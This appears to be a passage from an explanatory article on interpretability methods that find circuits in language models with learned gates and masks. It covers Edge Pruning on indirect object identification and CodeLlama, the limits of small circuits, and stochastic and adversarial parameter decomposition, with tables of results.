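The gates are hard concrete, and the network's weights stay frozen. Training minimises the KL divergence between the outputs of the full network and the circuit, while a second term pushes the share of closed connections towards a target. Training with gates only on connections tended to leave too many connections open, so the researchers also gave each component a gate that can close all its outgoing connections at once. After training, a cut-off sets every gate to 0 or 1.

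The main test was indirect object identification (IOI). In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The table compares three methods on GPT-2 Small, each removing about 96.6% of the connections. ACDC tests connections one at a time, while EAP uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once.

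| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At equal faithfulness, ACDC's circuit for this task had 2.65 times as many connections as Edge Pruning's. The difference between the methods was smaller on two simpler tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two tiny transformers built from known programs, one that reverses a list and one that tracks the share of x's so far. It recovered both circuits exactly.

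They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found two circuits, one using prompts with an instruction and the other using prompts with three solved examples.

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit for the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
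| Circuit for the examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared by both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share 653 connections, and each works fairly well on the other's prompts, so the model probably handles both kinds of prompt similarly. The accuracies are less impressive than they look because guessing between true and false gives about 50%. Even a circuit of a thousand connections is hard to interpret, and the researchers interpreted only a small region of it.

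A closed connection also still carries information from the corrupted prompt. For IOI, that prompt has different names from the real one but the same template, so $\tilde y_j$ retains much of the sentence. The circuit therefore shows which connections carry the difference between the two prompts, and may leave out others that the task requires. Replacing closed connections with zeros would remove the shared information, but the remaining components would then receive inputs unlike any in training.

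### Small circuits and their limits

Later work has applied learned masks to other parts of networks. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) puts gates on everything from whole blocks to single neurons. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) trains gates on connections, along with replacement vectors that are learned much like DiffMask's $b$.

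Comparisons with other methods are mixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks found much smaller circuits than gradient-based scores at every level of performance tested. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a gradient-based method has the best average score on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind.

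A small circuit that works may not be the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternatives with DiscoGP, which trains gates to find a small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour and without which the rest of the network performs poorly. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) has applied the same method to speech models. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two IOI circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each had 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

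The accuracy measure was lenient, since a circuit only had to rank the correct name above the other one. Fewer circuits meet a stricter target. When Edge Pruning optimized circuits to match the full output distribution, the two least similar IOI circuits from different random starts had an overlap of 0.34, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. When it optimized them to predict only the correct answer, the lowest overlap was 0.064.

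Circuits with different connections may also do the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits that copy a sequence of tokens, using common or rare tokens as input. The circuits differed in structure, but each generally worked on the other kinds of token too. In all but the smallest of five models, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. A difference in structure between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

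Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. On IOI, Edge Pruning circuits agreed with GPT-2 Small on more than 93% of the prompts it got right but only 11.4 to 17.6% of those it got wrong. Guessing randomly between the two names would have reproduced half the errors. The circuits mostly gave the correct answer where the network did not, so they captured how to do the task but left out whatever causes the network's errors.

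One reason may be that GPT-2 Small makes few mistakes on this task, 225 in a test set of 26,000 prompts, so they hardly affect a training loss averaged over all prompts. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a circuit for a different model, which answered science questions, also reproduced errors less well even though they made up 38% of the training prompts. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. In an IOI circuit that researchers had found by hand, restoring omitted attention heads raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

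Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem inside the network, because closing some connections changes what the remaining components receive. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by the usual score, which is based on KL divergence, and by how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on new prompts. Among circuits found by four discovery methods, the circuit with the better score agreed with the full network less often in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs.

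Some of these reversals are expected, since two probability distributions can be close and still favour different answers. To check the role of context, Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the original signals from the full network. In 96 of them, the other circuit then scored better. The replacement signals also mattered in a task about comparing years, where the reversal rate for the same pairs of circuits was 4.4% when the replacements came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. This comparison favours replacements from other prompts, because the researchers also used such signals to measure agreement. Even so, an optimised mask can score well partly because its components happen to work well with the replacements.

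### Parts that can go in any combination

All these tests use one mask per input or per task. A stricter test would require the output to stay about the same under many masks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) builds this requirement into training. Its method divides the network's weights into simpler parts and learns which parts are necessary for each input.

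A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W$. The method writes this matrix as a sum of components:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each component detects one pattern, $v_c$, in the layer's input and responds by adding a multiple of $u_c$ to the output. Training adjusts the components, but their sum must stay close to the original weights, so the network as a whole remains frozen.

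For each input, another network gives every component an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The component's mask can then take any value from $g_c$ to 1:

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 may be absent, half present or fully present, and the output should be the same in each case. During training, the method draws every $r_c$ at random and penalises any difference from the original output. Without a further penalty on the importances, it could set them all to 1 and never remove anything.

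Training can tune a fixed soft mask so that the errors from the weakened components cancel, for example by setting one gate to 0.14 and another to 0.31. Drawing the mask values at random from a range prevents this, because the output has to be right across the whole range. The range also includes the mask with every value at 1, which leaves the original network unchanged.

Suppose one component adds 2 to the score of the next word and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they would look unimportant in a test with a single mask. If any combination of components can be removed, removing only one of them changes the score by 2, so both need a high importance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the related point that even if removing any single part breaks a circuit, removing two parts together may leave it working.

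Testing parts of a network one at a time can miss how much the network depends on them. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 where removing any one barely affected IOI accuracy, which stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

The explanation from the digit task that kept a single 8 would fail the same requirement. Suppose it marks only the first 8 as important in the sequence 8, 3, 1, 8, 5. Removing the second 8 but keeping the 1 leaves one 8 and one 1, so the answer changes to no. An explanation that keeps both 8s passes the test, because the answer stays the same whichever of the other digits are present. It passes without including the 1, even though the network counted it, so the test reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it.

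Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method only on toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms. In larger networks, random draws rarely include the few combinations that do the most damage.

### VPD: masks chosen to do damage

A successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for those combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train it with two sets of masks. The first set is random, and gradient ascent chooses the second to change the output as much as possible within the permitted ranges. When they trained without the second set, they found permitted masks that made the network perform worse than random.

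The attack also guards against a new kind of code, which is possible because the components themselves are trainable. A decomposition could create a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the network's output on its own text, with an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. This decomposition would pass any test that removes all the unimportant components at once, but it would be a lookup table that shows nothing about how the network works. It fails when the unimportant components may stay in any combination, because those made for other texts interfere with the output.

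The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components remained in use after training, and on average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each position in a text. The table shows how well the network predicts text under different masks. Lower cross-entropy is better, and the last column shows how much of its original training the network would have needed to predict equally well.

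| Mask | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random values between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if $g$ is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if $g$ is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| $g$ itself, as a soft gate | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if $g$ is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

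Among the masks in the table that weaken or remove components, the random ones come closest to the original network. They are not sparse, however, because even a component with an importance of zero runs at half strength on average. A short explanation keeps only the components with some importance, and its figure is 2.94. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token is then about a fifth lower than in the original network.

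Using the importances directly as soft gates gives a higher loss, 2.99, with the same components. The importance $g$ is only a lower limit for the mask, so a component with an importance of 0.6 may matter at full strength. Rounding its gate up to 1 restores the strength it has in the original network. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 removes some components that contribute, and the loss rises to 3.02. Hard gates therefore do better in this comparison only if the cut-off is low enough.

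Bushnaq and colleagues report that the results in the sparse rows would be almost perfect if the training loss included those masks, but they consider such scores easy to game. A comparison with transcoders, which replace a network's feed-forward blocks with simpler stand-ins, supports their caution. The best transcoders trained on the original network's signals raised the loss by only 0.18 when tested the same way, which is better than VPD, which raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. But when each stand-in received signals that earlier stand-ins had altered, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5.

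### What the attacks leave in doubt

VPD's own results get much worse when the search for harmful masks runs longer. The next table shows the KL divergence from the original network's output. All the masks stay within the permitted ranges, so they weaken only components that are at least partly removable according to VPD.

| Steps of the attack | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
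| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A network that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked network is far worse than uniform guessing. Taken literally, the claim that unimportant components can be removed in any combination is false for this decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the literal claim is too strict. Networks often store more mechanisms than they have neurons, so unused mechanisms add a little noise to one another. Suppose 100 unused components each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. These shifts cancel out, and removing components at random makes little difference. But an attack can remove only the 50 that lower the score, which raises it by 0.5 even though the components are unimportant in any practical sense.

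To make such tricks harder, the attack must use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 texts in a batch. A mask that harms many texts at once suggests a systematic flaw, so the high divergences are harder to dismiss as noise. But the attack can still adjust tens of thousands of values, so it may be fitting that particular batch. Testing the harmful masks on new texts would help show which explanation is right. The true worst case could be worse than 40.2, since the researchers describe their search method as relatively primitive.

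They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the changes people want to make to a network. In one such test, they edited one component by hand and changed the model's predictions of emoticons as intended. This is direct evidence about that component, but it doesn't show that the other 10,000 components are equally well separated.

The components also vary between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with the closest one from a run with a different random seed, and the average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.01 before training, so the runs agree far more than they would by chance, though their components still differ considerably. Like Chen and colleagues, they think there may be many equally good ways to divide the same network into components.
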